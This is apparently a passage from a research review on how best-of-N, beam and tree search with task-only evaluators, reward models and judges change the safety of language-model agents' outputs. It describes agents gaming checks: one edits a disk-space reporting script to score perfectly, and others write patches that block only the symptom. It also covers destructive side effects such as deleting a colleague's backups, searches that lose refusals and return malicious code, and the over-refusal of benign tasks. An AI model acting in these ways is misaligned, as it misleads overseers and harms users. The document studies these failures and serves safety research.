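ENVS can try a destructive action without lasting damage because its virtual machines are disposable. On a live system, as in the disk-space example, the damage would remain even if the search rejected that branch.

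*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a search run on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The search takes the most promising page it has reached, and GPT-4o judges 20 times whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). The average of these scores is the page's value. The agent then proposes up to five next actions, and the search executes each one. To return to an earlier page, it resets the whole site and repeats the actions that led there. With the paper's limit of 20 scored pages, a search can execute nearly 100 trial actions before it chooses a path. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 web tasks, the search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

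A real shop cannot be reset after each trial order. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and say that real deployments must exclude destructive actions, which irreversibly change a site. They suggest training a classifier to predict which actions are destructive, writing rules by hand to put certain pages off limits, or building a constraint into the value function.

The last option depends on when the scoring happens. In the algorithm as described, the search executes an action first and scores the resulting page only when that page comes up for expansion. If the action places an order, a low score for the confirmation page comes too late to stop it. To prevent the harm, the check has to score the proposed action before the search executes it.

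Running whole attempts and choosing the best one doesn't avoid the problem. Koh and colleagues consider this less practical than their tree search, partly because the agent has to finish each attempt before the evaluator can score it, which makes destructive actions harder to prevent. In their tests on 200 tasks, its success rate levelled off at about 30%, while tree search reached 37%.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a system that simulates candidate actions instead of trying each one. A language model describes what would happen after each action, and a second prompt scores the imagined result for progress on the task. WebDreamer executes only the action with the highest score, then looks at the real page and repeats the process.

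WebDreamer succeeded on 23.6% of VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent that simply acts and 26.2% for Koh's tree search. WebDreamer took about as many real steps as the simple agent, while the tree search took two to three times as many. Gu and colleagues could not run the tree search on 100 tasks from live websites because nobody can reset the sites, but WebDreamer raised the success rate on those tasks from 26% to 37%.

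Simulation prevents harm from the branches the system rejects, but not from the one it chooses. The scoring prompt asks only about progress, so if the model imagines that changing a privacy setting would complete the task, the system will change it. The simulation can also be wrong. When Gu and colleagues simulated two or three steps ahead, the benefit shrank, largely because the model imagined actions that the page didn't offer. They therefore used one step, which is too short to predict harm that appears later.

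### Adding security and side-effect checks

People can write better tests. BaxBench and SusVibes both include checks that distinguish a program that works and is secure from one that only works. These checks have to run alongside the functional tests, because an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out this problem and uses the share of attempts that pass both suites as its main measure.

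Security checks take a lot of work to write. Security experts wrote the BaxBench attacks and refined them against human- and machine-written programs. Zhao and colleagues began with more than 20,000 security repairs and ended with 186 tasks. They also had to review every security test by hand, because a test written for one repair may reject a different solution that is just as secure.

Even good security tests cover only the attacks their writers thought of, so Vero and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on security. *PatchBench* (2026) tested agents' repairs of known security holes with the original attack, then with related attacks and harmless inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 81 patches that stopped the original attack but failed the further tests. In 41 of these, the agent had added a narrow check that blocked the symptom without fixing the cause. Other patches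 rejected legitimate inputs.

Tests can also pass for the wrong reason. *SecProbe* (2026) found repairs that protected one route to a sensitive operation but left another open. The agent's own tests can miss the open route if a different check rejects the test request, because the test only sees the rejection it expected.

Static analysers flag suspicious patterns in code without running it, so they need no hand-written attacks. *BaxBench* rejects them as a measure of security because they raise false alarms and miss whole classes of weakness. They may be more useful as an extra filter. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses one to flag patches that have already passed the functional tests, followed by manual review of the flagged code. In one confirmed case, the agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the shell command that allowed the attack in place.

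Side effects on a computer are harder to cover because the list of things an agent should leave alone is open-ended. A checker could compare the whole disk before and after the task and flag any unexpected change. It would need to know which changes the task justifies, and on a desktop like the ones Zhou and colleagues built, where other programs are active, it would also need to determine whether the agent made each change. It would still miss effects elsewhere, such as an order placed with a shop. Koh, Gu, Zhou and their colleagues did not test such a checker, so their results don't show how many of the branches they counted as successes also did damage.

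## If the evaluator ignores safety, does search stay as safe as the proposer?

Even when the evaluator scores only task success, the safety of the final answer depends on both the proposer and the evaluator. The evaluator picks among candidates the proposer has written, so if the proposer never writes an unsafe candidate, search cannot return one. But most proposers occasionally write unsafe candidates, and the evaluator then affects how often one reaches the user.

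The unsafe share stays the same at every size of search only if the scores are statistically independent of safety, meaning that safe and unsafe candidates are equally likely to get any given score. An evaluator that ignores safety can still fail this condition, because unsafe candidates may be better or worse at the task than safe ones. In the disk-space example, the unsafe step was better for the task. How much the unsafe share changes depends on how the search uses the scores.

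### A check that passes or fails each candidate

Let $u$ be the share of the proposer's candidates that are unsafe, $p_u$ the probability that an unsafe candidate passes the check, and $p_s$ the probability that a safe one passes. Of all candidates, a fraction $u\,p_u$ are unsafe and pass, and a fraction $(1-u)\,p_s$ are safe and pass. The unsafe share among the passing candidates is therefore

$$u' = \frac{u\,p_u}{u\,p_u + (1-u)\,p_s}$$

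Suppose a model has to repair a program, and 5% of its candidate repairs work by switching off a security check. These unsafe repairs pass the tests 60% of the time, while safe ones pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 30 of the 50 unsafe repairs and 285 of the 950 safe ones pass. So 30 of the 315 passing candidates are unsafe, or 9.5%, nearly double the proposer's 5%.

The number of samples, $N$, doesn't appear in the formula. More samples produce more passing candidates, but in the same proportions, so the first candidate to pass has a 9.5% chance of being unsafe whether the search needed three samples or three hundred. A larger $N$ raises the chance that at least one candidate passes, in this example from 31.5% with one sample to 98% with ten.

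Failed candidates are safer than average here, since only 20 of the 685 are unsafe. If the search returns a failed candidate when nothing passes, the overall unsafe share rises from 5% with one sample to 6.4% with two and 8.1% with four, and levels off at 9.5%.

The formula is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{u'}{1-u'} = \frac{p_u}{p_s}\cdot\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The check multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by the pass ratio $p_u/p_s$. Here the ratio is 2, so odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19. When the ratio is 1, the check doesn't change the odds. The two website calculators come close to this case because both pass an arithmetic-only test suite. When the ratio is below 1, the search makes the output safer. If careful repairs passed 60% of the time and unsafe ones 30%, the unsafe share would fall from 5% to 2.6%. The ratio is below 1 whenever the unsafe mistake also breaks the task, as with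 a misplaced decimal point in a medicine dose.

The ratio is hard to find in published results. In BaxBench, around half of the working programs were vulnerable, which gives only $u'$. To tell whether testing raised or lowered the share of insecure programs, one would also need to know how many of the failing programs were insecure, and a program that does nothing can't be attacked. So the BaxBench results don't show amplification.

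### Requests the model should refuse

For a harmful request, the pass ratio can be infinite. Suppose a user asks for a malicious program and the evaluator checks only whether the program runs. A refusal fails because it contains no program, so every candidate that passes is harmful, and $u'$ is 100% at any $N$.

More samples now do real damage, because they make it more likely that something passes. If the proposer complies in 10% of its samples, and half of those attempts work, each sample has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a search of $N$ samples finds a passing answer is $1 - 0.95^N$:

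| Samples | Proposer complies 10% of the time | Proposer complies 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |

The proposer that complies 10% of the time would look fairly safe in an ordinary test with one answer per request, but a search with 50 samples almost always finds the harmful program. With the safer proposer, the search reaches the same 92% chance of finding it at about 500 samples. Making the proposer ten times safer therefore lets a developer use roughly ten times as many samples at the same risk.

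These figures assume that every sample has the same chance of complying, which probably isn't true of real refusals. Suppose the proposer always complies with one harmful request in ten and always refuses the rest. It still complies 10% of the time on average, but the search now succeeds on at most 10% of the requests, however many samples it takes. The same average refusal rate can therefore produce a 10% or a 92% success rate at $N = 50$, and a tester has to sample each request many times to tell these apart.

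### The highest score wins

When scores are graded rather than pass/fail, best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate, which may differ a lot from a typical one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of training on human preferences, warns that a larger $N$ may make it easier to find outputs that exploit errors in a reward model.

Suppose 2% of the candidates from the agent that frees disk space edit the script that reports free space. These candidates report a perfect result and outscore all honest ones, so the search returns one whenever it samples at least one. With $N$ samples, this happens with probability $1 - 0.98^N$, which is 2% for one sample, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. The probability keeps rising towards 1 instead of levelling off as it did with the pass/fail check, because one cheating candidate beats any number of honest ones.

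Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for the change. It covers any bad behaviour, and applied to safety it reads

$$u_N - u = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $u_N$ is the unsafe share of the answers that best-of-N returns and $g$ is 1 for an unsafe candidate and 0 for a safe one. $U$ is the candidate's rank, given as the fraction of the proposer's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. A candidate that beats 90% of the others has a $U$ of 0.9. The covariance is taken over the proposer's own samples, and it is positive when unsafe candidates tend to have larger values of $U^{N-1}$. Raising $U$ to a high power shrinks everything except the ranks near 1, so as $N$ grows only the very best-scoring candidates matter. For the cheating agent, the formula gives $1 - 0.98^N - 0.02$, in agreement with the direct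 calculation. It needs scores that don't tie, which is why a pass/fail check requires its own arithmetic.

The independence condition follows from this formula. For the change to be zero at every $N$, the averages of $U$, $U^2$, $U^3$ and so on must all be the same for safe and unsafe candidates. Because ranks lie between 0 and 1, this requires the two groups to have identical distributions of ranks, not just equal average scores.

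The difference between the average and the top matters in practice, because it can make a small search look safe. Suppose again that 2% of candidates are unsafe, but nine in ten of these are clumsy and score below every safe candidate. The remaining one in ten outscores everything. On average, the unsafe candidates score far worse than the safe ones. The unsafe share of the selected answers is:

| Samples | Unsafe candidates all score highest | One in ten scores highest, the rest lowest |
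|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |

In the last column, the unsafe share falls at two samples, returns to the proposer's level at ten, and reaches nine times that level at a hundred. A developer who tested only two samples would conclude that search improves safety, and one who tested only ten would see no effect. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about training, where rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change when the optimization is strong.

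They also tested whether score gaps predict the direction in which search moves behaviour, using sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all of them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Under best-of-$N$, the rate of sycophantic answers rose with $N$ on those prompts and fell on the rest. Reward models aren't task-only evaluators, and sycophancy is a mild failure compared with malware. But the experiment supports the idea that search moves behaviour toward whatever the evaluator scores higher, and it means a developer can estimate the direction of the change from a sample of scored candidates before running a large search.

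Average quality can improve while bad answers become more common. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) ran ordinary best-of-N on 1,000 prompts from IMDB, a collection of film reviews. As $N$ went from 1 to 32, the average true quality of the selected answers rose, but the number of unacceptable answers that the evaluator rated as good also rose, from 104 to 210. "Unacceptable" meant poor quality, not danger, so the result shows only that such an increase can occur despite a better average. The same thing can happen with an imperfect safety filter, since the search can still select whatever the filter misses.

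### Pruning at every level

Best-of-N selects once, while beam search selects after every step, so a small advantage for unsafe branches can compound. If unsafe branches survive each round of pruning at twice the rate of safe ones, each round doubles the odds. Starting from 5%, the odds go from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, then 4 to 19 and 8 to 19. The unsafe share is 9.5% after one level, 17% after two and 30% after three. With a different survival ratio $\rho_\ell$ at each level $\ell$, the general form is

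$$\frac{u_L}{1-u_L} = \frac{u}{1-u}\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\rho_\ell$$

where $u_L$ is the unsafe share after $L$ levels. A ratio of one half at each of three levels would bring 5% down to 0.7%, so repeated pruning can also compound a safety advantage.

This calculation assumes a large pool of branches, so that the actual proportions stay close to the expected ones, but real beams are small. If a search starts from four candidates, there is an 81% chance that none is unsafe, which leaves pruning nothing to amplify. The unsafe share therefore cannot exceed 19%, even if search selects an unsafe branch every time one appears.

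The calculation also assumes that safe branches stay safe and unsafe branches stay unsafe. Only the second part is realistic for agents. A plan that deletes the backups in step one still includes that deletion after later steps, but a plan that starts harmlessly can go wrong in step three. Suppose each new step turns 5% of the safe branches unsafe. Without an evaluator, 14% of three-step plans would end up unsafe. With pruning that favours unsafe branches two to one after each step, the figure is 44%. Steps that undo the harm, such as restoring a file, would lower it.

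The survival ratio probably also varies between levels. An evaluator may score two plans equally at the first step but very differently at the last, when the shortcut has worked. Monte Carlo tree search favours the same branches as pruning, but it can return to the others, so the formula does not describe it exactly.

### A search that lost most of its refusals

All of these figures are calculated from invented rates. The nearest experiment on a language-model system is in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether agents that improve themselves become less safe. One of its tests used AFlow, a system that searches for better ways of organising calls to a language model.

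*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes its search as a variant of Monte Carlo tree search in which each node is a complete workflow, a program that sets which prompts to send to the model, in what order, and what to do with the replies. In each round, the system picks an earlier workflow, usually with some preference for those that scored well. A language model then rewrites its prompts or structure, using a record of which past changes helped. The system runs the new workflow several times on a set of problems and stores the score. The search aims to maximise a numerical measure of task performance, and this objective has no term for safety.

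Shao and colleagues ran this search for 20 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with unit tests. The initial workflow asked the model for an answer once. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. They then tested the initial workflow and the best evolved one on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious code in eight categories of malware. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a clear refusal.

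| Share of RedCode-Gen requests | Initial workflow | After 20 rounds | With a safety instruction added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Refusals fell from 58 to 9 out of 160 requests. The model's weights did not change, so the proposer in the narrow sense was the same.

The evolved workflow asks the model for three independent solutions and then has it choose the most consistent one, which AFlow calls an ensemble step. This is best-of-3 with a language-model judge, so the search over workflows produced a small search over answers. The workflow looked harmless, but Shao and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the ensemble step, which they say can amplify unsafe behaviour by selecting a more detailed but more harmful solution. In their example, the user requested a program that sends spam on orders from a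 remote server. Two of the three solutions sent the spam but only printed a message claiming to contact the server. The third connected to the server and fetched commands. The ensemble step chose the third because it followed the description most closely, although the other two were more alike.

The example is convincing, but the percentages suggest that it explains only a small part of the rise in attack success. All three of its solutions were already harmful. Attacks succeeded on 85% of the requests that the initial workflow did not refuse, and on 88% of those that the evolved workflow did not refuse. Nearly all of the rise therefore came from the loss of refusals, and very little came from more effective malware in the answers that contained code.

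An ensemble step could also cause the loss of refusals if it discards a refusal whenever another draft contains code. If the three drafts were independent and each refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues observed. But they ran RedCode-Gen at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model's answers to the same request nearly identical. Three similar drafts would mostly refuse together or comply together, so the ensemble step would seldom have a refusal to discard.

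Another possible explanation is that the search may have settled on prompts that make the model more inclined to write code whatever the request, since AFlow can rewrite prompts and HumanEval never rewards a refusal. Another test in the same paper shows how much a prompt can reduce refusals. Shao and colleagues took a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B and added notes from its own earlier programming work to its prompt. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen dropped from 99.4% to 54.4%, with no ensemble step.

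Shao and colleagues added a sentence to the ensemble step telling the model to avoid choosing unsafe or harmful solutions. The refusal rate rose only from 5.6% to 13.1%, well short of the original 36.3%. Either the model followed the instruction poorly, or most sets of three drafts contained no refusal that it could choose. In the second case, the evolved workflow had made the proposer's output less safe, and an evaluator that only picks among the drafts could not have fixed that. Counting the refusals in the individual drafts would distinguish the two explanations.

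AFlow searched over workflows, not reasoning steps, and never scored a malicious request during the search, so the selection arithmetic applies to the ensemble step but not to the 20 rounds that produced it. The result covers one model, one evolved workflow and one benchmark, and the model already complied with more than half of that benchmark's requests before the search began. Changes in the software around the model can also move refusals without any search. In a separate comparison using a memory system, the same model refused 46.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests before it had accumulated any memory, ten points more than in the initial AFlow workflow. That difference is smaller than the 31-point fall in refusals with AFlow.

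Most importantly, Shao and colleagues did not run the same search with safety included in the score. Their experiment therefore shows that a search guided only by task performance can end in a less safe system, but not how much of the loss a different score would have prevented. They describe the added instruction as a patch applied after people had noticed the problem, and note that it is hard to predict before the search which steps of the final workflow will need one.

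## Do reward models and language-model judges bring their own values into the scores?

Reward models and judges are language models that learned from a vast amount of text and often went through safety training. That earlier training can affect their scores even when a developer asks only whether an answer is good or correct. This influence could make a search safer than its stated objective suggests, or push the search in a direction nobody chose.

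Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from evaluators that scored finished answers outside any search. There is little direct evidence from evaluators that chose among candidates during a search.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then looked up how each model had ranked the words on two lists from psychology. One covers "agency", meaning individual goals and achievement, with words such as "success" and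 "skills". The other covers "communion", meaning relationships with others, with words such as "love" and "friends".

The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the ranking reflects a value. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and one of degree, since communion words did well in both groups. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

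A second set of word lists gave a less clear result. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the order stayed the same when the question asked for the worst thing. Those differences may therefore reflect a bias toward certain words more than a judgment of what is good.

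To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the base models. The same split between agency and communion appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to words, both after chat training and in versions that had only learned to predict text. They also expressed the difference between the two families as a reward. For any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, one can treat the second as the result of training the first on the reward

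$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\beta$ is a constant and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Used directly, this formula gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the team multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, the highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing" question was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

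In the most informative experiment, Christian and colleagues built one reward model on Llama 3.2 3B and another on Gemma 2 2B, using the same 77,000 human preferences and the same settings. The gap between the two models' values was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs on a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also kept a large gap, possibly because that team's method preserves the base model's ability to write text.

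This is good evidence that a reward model's scores depend partly on its base model, but weaker evidence about safety. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might score deleting a colleague's backups high or low. Preference data often includes harmful answers, and Christian and colleagues accept that preference training deals effectively with harmful content. The labels of a PRM for mathematics don't cover harm, so whatever the base model learned about harm could survive training more easily. It could also have no effect on the scores. These experiments included no PRMs, so they don't show which is the case.

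### Does safety come with the base model?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to safety. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the evaluator sees one correct response and three incorrect ones and has to score the correct one highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The safety part has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines the request and three that comply. In one example, a user wants a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response refuses because of the risk of infection and scarring.

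The 21 evaluators that Malik and colleagues list as the best overall chose the refusal 88% to 97% of the time, but their accuracy at following precise instructions was only 35% to 66%. General language models used as judges did slightly worse on safety than the best trained reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.1% and Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5%, while a reward model built on Gemma scored 96.9%.

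A unit test never passes a refusal, but these figures suggest that if a search on a harmful request produced one refusal and three harmful answers, these evaluators would usually return the refusal. However, declining is the correct response to every prompt in the safety part, so an evaluator that preferred refusals everywhere would score 100%. The benchmark also covers only harmful requests, not side effects or illegitimate means. Its wrong answers may be easier to spot than those in a real search, because most recent models refused these prompts correctly and the team had to collect compliant responses from weak models, from models with little safety training, or by using system prompts that bypass the safety training.

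Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models of their own, which makes it possible to compare base models. The following are the best reward models they obtained from each base model with the same combined preference data:

| Base model | Mathematics (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, text prediction only | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Tulu 8B, first stage of chat training | 57.9 | 89.8 |
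| Tulu 8B, after reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 7B, text prediction only | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The Allen Institute for AI built the Tulu models by giving Llama 8B its own chat training. Both kinds of chat training on Llama raised the reward model's safety score by several points, as one would expect if some safety training carries over. Chat training on Qwen lowered the score by about three points. A developer choosing a mathematics evaluator from this table would pick Qwen 7B Instruct, which has the lowest safety score in it.

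The evidence for inheritance is weaker than it looks in the table, because training settings alone changed the safety score by similar amounts. With one base model (first-stage Tulu) and one dataset, the safety score ranged from 64.9% to 82.2% depending on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. For a reward model built on Qwen 7B Instruct, a second pass lowered the score from 88.0% to 78.4%, a drop as large as the gap between the Qwen and Llama Instruct rows.

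The choice of preference data had a more consistent effect. Malik and colleagues used two collections, Skywork and Tulu. On all five chat-trained base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Skywork data gave a safety score 5 to 9 points higher than the Tulu data. The Tulu preferences came from GPT-4o, which compared pairs of responses, so a reward model trained on them could acquire GPT-4o's values through the labels. Nobody relabelled the same pairs with a different judge in this experiment, so GPT-4o's influence can't be separated from that of the prompts and responses.

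Together, the results suggest that labels determine the scores on matters they address, and that the base model has more influence elsewhere. Labels can override the base model. One reward model trained on deliberately reversed preferences averaged 6.1% on the benchmark, far below guessing.

All of these results are indirect. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in a real best-of-16 search and found that the average benchmark score predicted the search's success well, with a correlation of 0.87. But the seven test sets covered mathematics, programming, factual questions, general reasoning and following instructions. None measured harm, so the study didn't show whether a high safety score predicts a safer search.

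### Familiar text and disagreement between reward models

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight models and had their reward models rank the responses. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the same pattern held for the other two families. It also held when the team separated the reward models by training data.

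A scoring bonus for one model's text may have little effect in a search with a single proposer, because it would raise every candidate's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. If the candidates came from several models, the search would favour one of them for reasons unrelated to quality. The bonus could also matter with a single proposer if it rewards typical phrasing, since some candidates are more typical than others. A safe answer that the proposer rarely gives would then be at a disadvantage.

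Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also showed, in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, that five reward models disagreed with each other. They were studying how fine-tuning (further training on a specialised dataset) weakens a chat model's safety even when the data is harmless. They had a language model rewrite the answers in several datasets as itemised lists without changing the meaning, and training on the rewritten answers usually weakened safety less. Llama-3 gave unsafe responses to 96% of harmful questions that used adversarial tricks after training on the original medical answers, and to 70% after training on the rewritten ones.

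Li and colleagues expected good reward models to score the rewritten answers higher, but most did not. On the medical data, one reward model scored the rewritten version lower in 86% of cases, while another did so in 8%. The team concluded that reward models often fail to reflect human preferences about safety.

That conclusion goes too far, because both versions of each answer were harmless and a reward model has no obvious way to predict how an answer's layout will affect a model trained on it. The experiment doesn't show how these reward models would score a dangerous answer beside a safe one. But it does show that two respected reward models can rank the same pairs of answers in opposite order, so a developer who changes the reward model may change what a search returns. Scoring one fixed pool of candidate answers with different reward models would show whether the choice of reward model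 also affects the safety of the answers returned.

### What search systems ask their judge to score

Unlike a reward model, a judge can be told what to score. Koh and colleagues, whose web agent searches over copies of real sites, define the value of a page as the expected reward from it, where the reward is 1 if the agent completes the user's instruction and 0 if it doesn't. This definition has no term for harm. The judge receives the instruction and screenshots of the pages visited so far, so even if it were told to score side effects, it would miss changes that don't appear on screen, such as those to database entries.

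The other search judges discussed so far have similar instructions. WebDreamer, which simulates web actions, has its judge score progress on the task, and the evolved AFlow workflow has its model pick the most consistent of three drafts. If safety affects the scores in systems like these, that effect has to come from the judge's training.

A judge's training could affect the scores in several ways. The developer can write an instruction that draws on it, or it can influence a score that is supposed to measure correctness. The judge may also refuse to give a score. If the judge and the proposer come from the same model family, they may overlook the same dangers.

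### An explicit instruction about harm

The clearest example of an explicit instruction comes from training rather than search. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method for training agents that use tools. The agent can end a task by calling a refusal tool. A judge compares two complete runs of the same task and decides which is better, or whether they are equal.

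The judge's prompt contains three rules. If the task is harmful, the agent should refuse straight away, and trying to complete the task safely doesn't count. If the task is benign, the agent should not refuse, even if broken tools prevent it from finishing. In borderline cases, the judge should "prefer helpful completion over refusal". Agarwal and colleagues included the last two rules because they worried about agents becoming too defensive.

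For each task, the agent makes four runs, and the judge compares every pair. A run's reward is its number of wins, with half a point for a tie:

$$R(t_i) = \sum_{j\neq i} P(t_i, t_j)$$

Here $P(t_i,t_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers run $t_i$ to run $t_j$, 0.5 if they tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. Run A refuses at once, run B makes the image and then refuses, and runs C and D both post the video. A beats the other three runs and scores 3, B beats C and D and scores 2, and C and D tie with each other and score 0.5 each. Comparing pairs ranks A above B, whereas a check on whether the agent posted the video would score them the same.

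Agarwal and colleagues tested the trained agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs malicious tasks with benign ones of similar complexity:

| Agent | Harmful tasks refused, before → after | Benign tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

Phi-4 started out very cautious. After training, it refused far fewer benign tasks, but it also refused fewer harmful ones, and its average harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The judge's rules favor both helping and refusing, so they would plausibly push an overcautious model towards helping and a more compliant model towards refusing. The training also added a separate safety-checking step and rewards for correct formatting, so the changes can't be attributed to the judge alone.

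The same scoring would work in a best-of-4 search, where the system returns the run with the most wins. Agarwal and colleagues didn't try this, so their results are indirect evidence about search. In one case they analysed, the judge preferred whichever of the two runs it read first about 60% of the time. This bias would be worse in a search than in training, where random ordering evens it out over thousands of comparisons. A search makes each choice once, so an unlucky order could decide a close one.

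The rules also mostly concern whether the task is harmful. In the disk-space example, the user's request is benign but one of the steps is harmful. Under the prompt, the judge should not assume that an action is harmful unless it is "clearly and explicitly unsafe". A judge might or might not decide that deleting a colleague's backups meets that standard.

The direct evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who added a safety instruction to AFlow's ensemble step. This restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals, though the judge may often have had no refusal among the answers it could choose from.

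### Leaks into a correctness score

A developer who asks only about correctness may still get a score that reflects other things. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested language-model judges for twelve kinds of bias. They took a question with one or more answers, changed something that should not affect the verdict, and checked whether the verdict changed. The change might be a longer answer, an invented book citation, or a statement that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. A language model made the changes under instructions to preserve the answer's correctness as far as possible.

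Ye and colleagues used mathematics and science questions, the material that search systems handle most, in three of their tests. They lengthened the answers, put flaws in the reasoning, or rewrote the answers in an emotional tone. In one example, an answer about which of two decimals is larger expresses regret about "the cruelty of reality". Across the six language models they tested, significant biases persisted in certain tasks, though the more advanced models did well overall.

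So asking a judge only about correctness doesn't keep other things from affecting its score. But none of the twelve biases concerns harm, so this evidence is indirect. A judge whose safety values affected its scores would mark down working code that contains a back door, even when asked only whether the code works.

Even a weak influence from a judge's own values could decide many choices, because judges often give tied scores. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models tended to give several of the four responses the same rating. If two plans for freeing disk space both deserve an 8, a slight bias against deleting other people's files would settle the choice. It would not if the task scores were far apart, as in the original example.

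A judge focused on correctness should score a refusal near zero, because it contains no answer, but a judge with safety training might score it highly as the right response. A high score would help the search keep refusals of harmful requests. But if the proposer refused a harmless request by mistake, a high score would lead the search to return the refusal even when better candidates existed. Agarwal and colleagues' rule about benign tasks is meant to prevent this error.

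The direct evidence points against relying on a model's safety training to influence its scores. In Shao and colleagues' spam example, the model chose the most harmful of three programs, even though the same model refused over a third of such requests when it answered them itself. This is a single example, and all three programs were harmful.

### When the judge refuses to score

A judge with safety training may also decline to rate a candidate, or a filter around it may block the request. Malik and colleagues note that the safety filters of commercial models may have blocked some of their judging requests in the safety part of the benchmark. A search needs a score to continue, so when one is missing, the programmer has to decide what number to use.

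Suppose a search averages 20 ratings for each page, as Koh and colleagues' search does, and reaches a page where the next step would expose customers' private data. Twelve of the ratings average 0.75, and the other eight are refusals. A safer page scores 0.60.

| How the program treats a refusal | Score of the risky page | Page the search prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | 0.45 | Safer page |
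| Counts it as 0.5 | 0.65 | Risky page |
| Leaves it out of the average | 0.75 | Risky page |

The judge behaves the same way in all three rows, but whether its caution has any effect depends on a line of code that a programmer may have written to handle network errors.

Counting a refusal as 0 works like a veto if every rating is a refusal. In Koh and colleagues' algorithm, the best score starts at 0 and a page replaces the current best only if it scores higher, so a page that scores 0 is never selected. But judges also refuse by mistake. A judge that refuses to read a description of a security attack would reject a repair that explains the attack as well as one that leaves the system open to it. In Monte Carlo tree search, the zero would also lower the averages of all the earlier steps on that path, so harmless branches that share those steps would lose value too.

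The judge may be refusing because of the user's request rather than the candidate. It would then refuse to rate every candidate, including those that decline the request. All the scores would be equal, and the search would use its tie-breaking rule. If it returns the first candidate, the search is as safe as one sample from the proposer. If it returns the candidate to which the proposer assigned the highest probability, the result could be more or less safe than that.

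### Blind spots shared with the proposer

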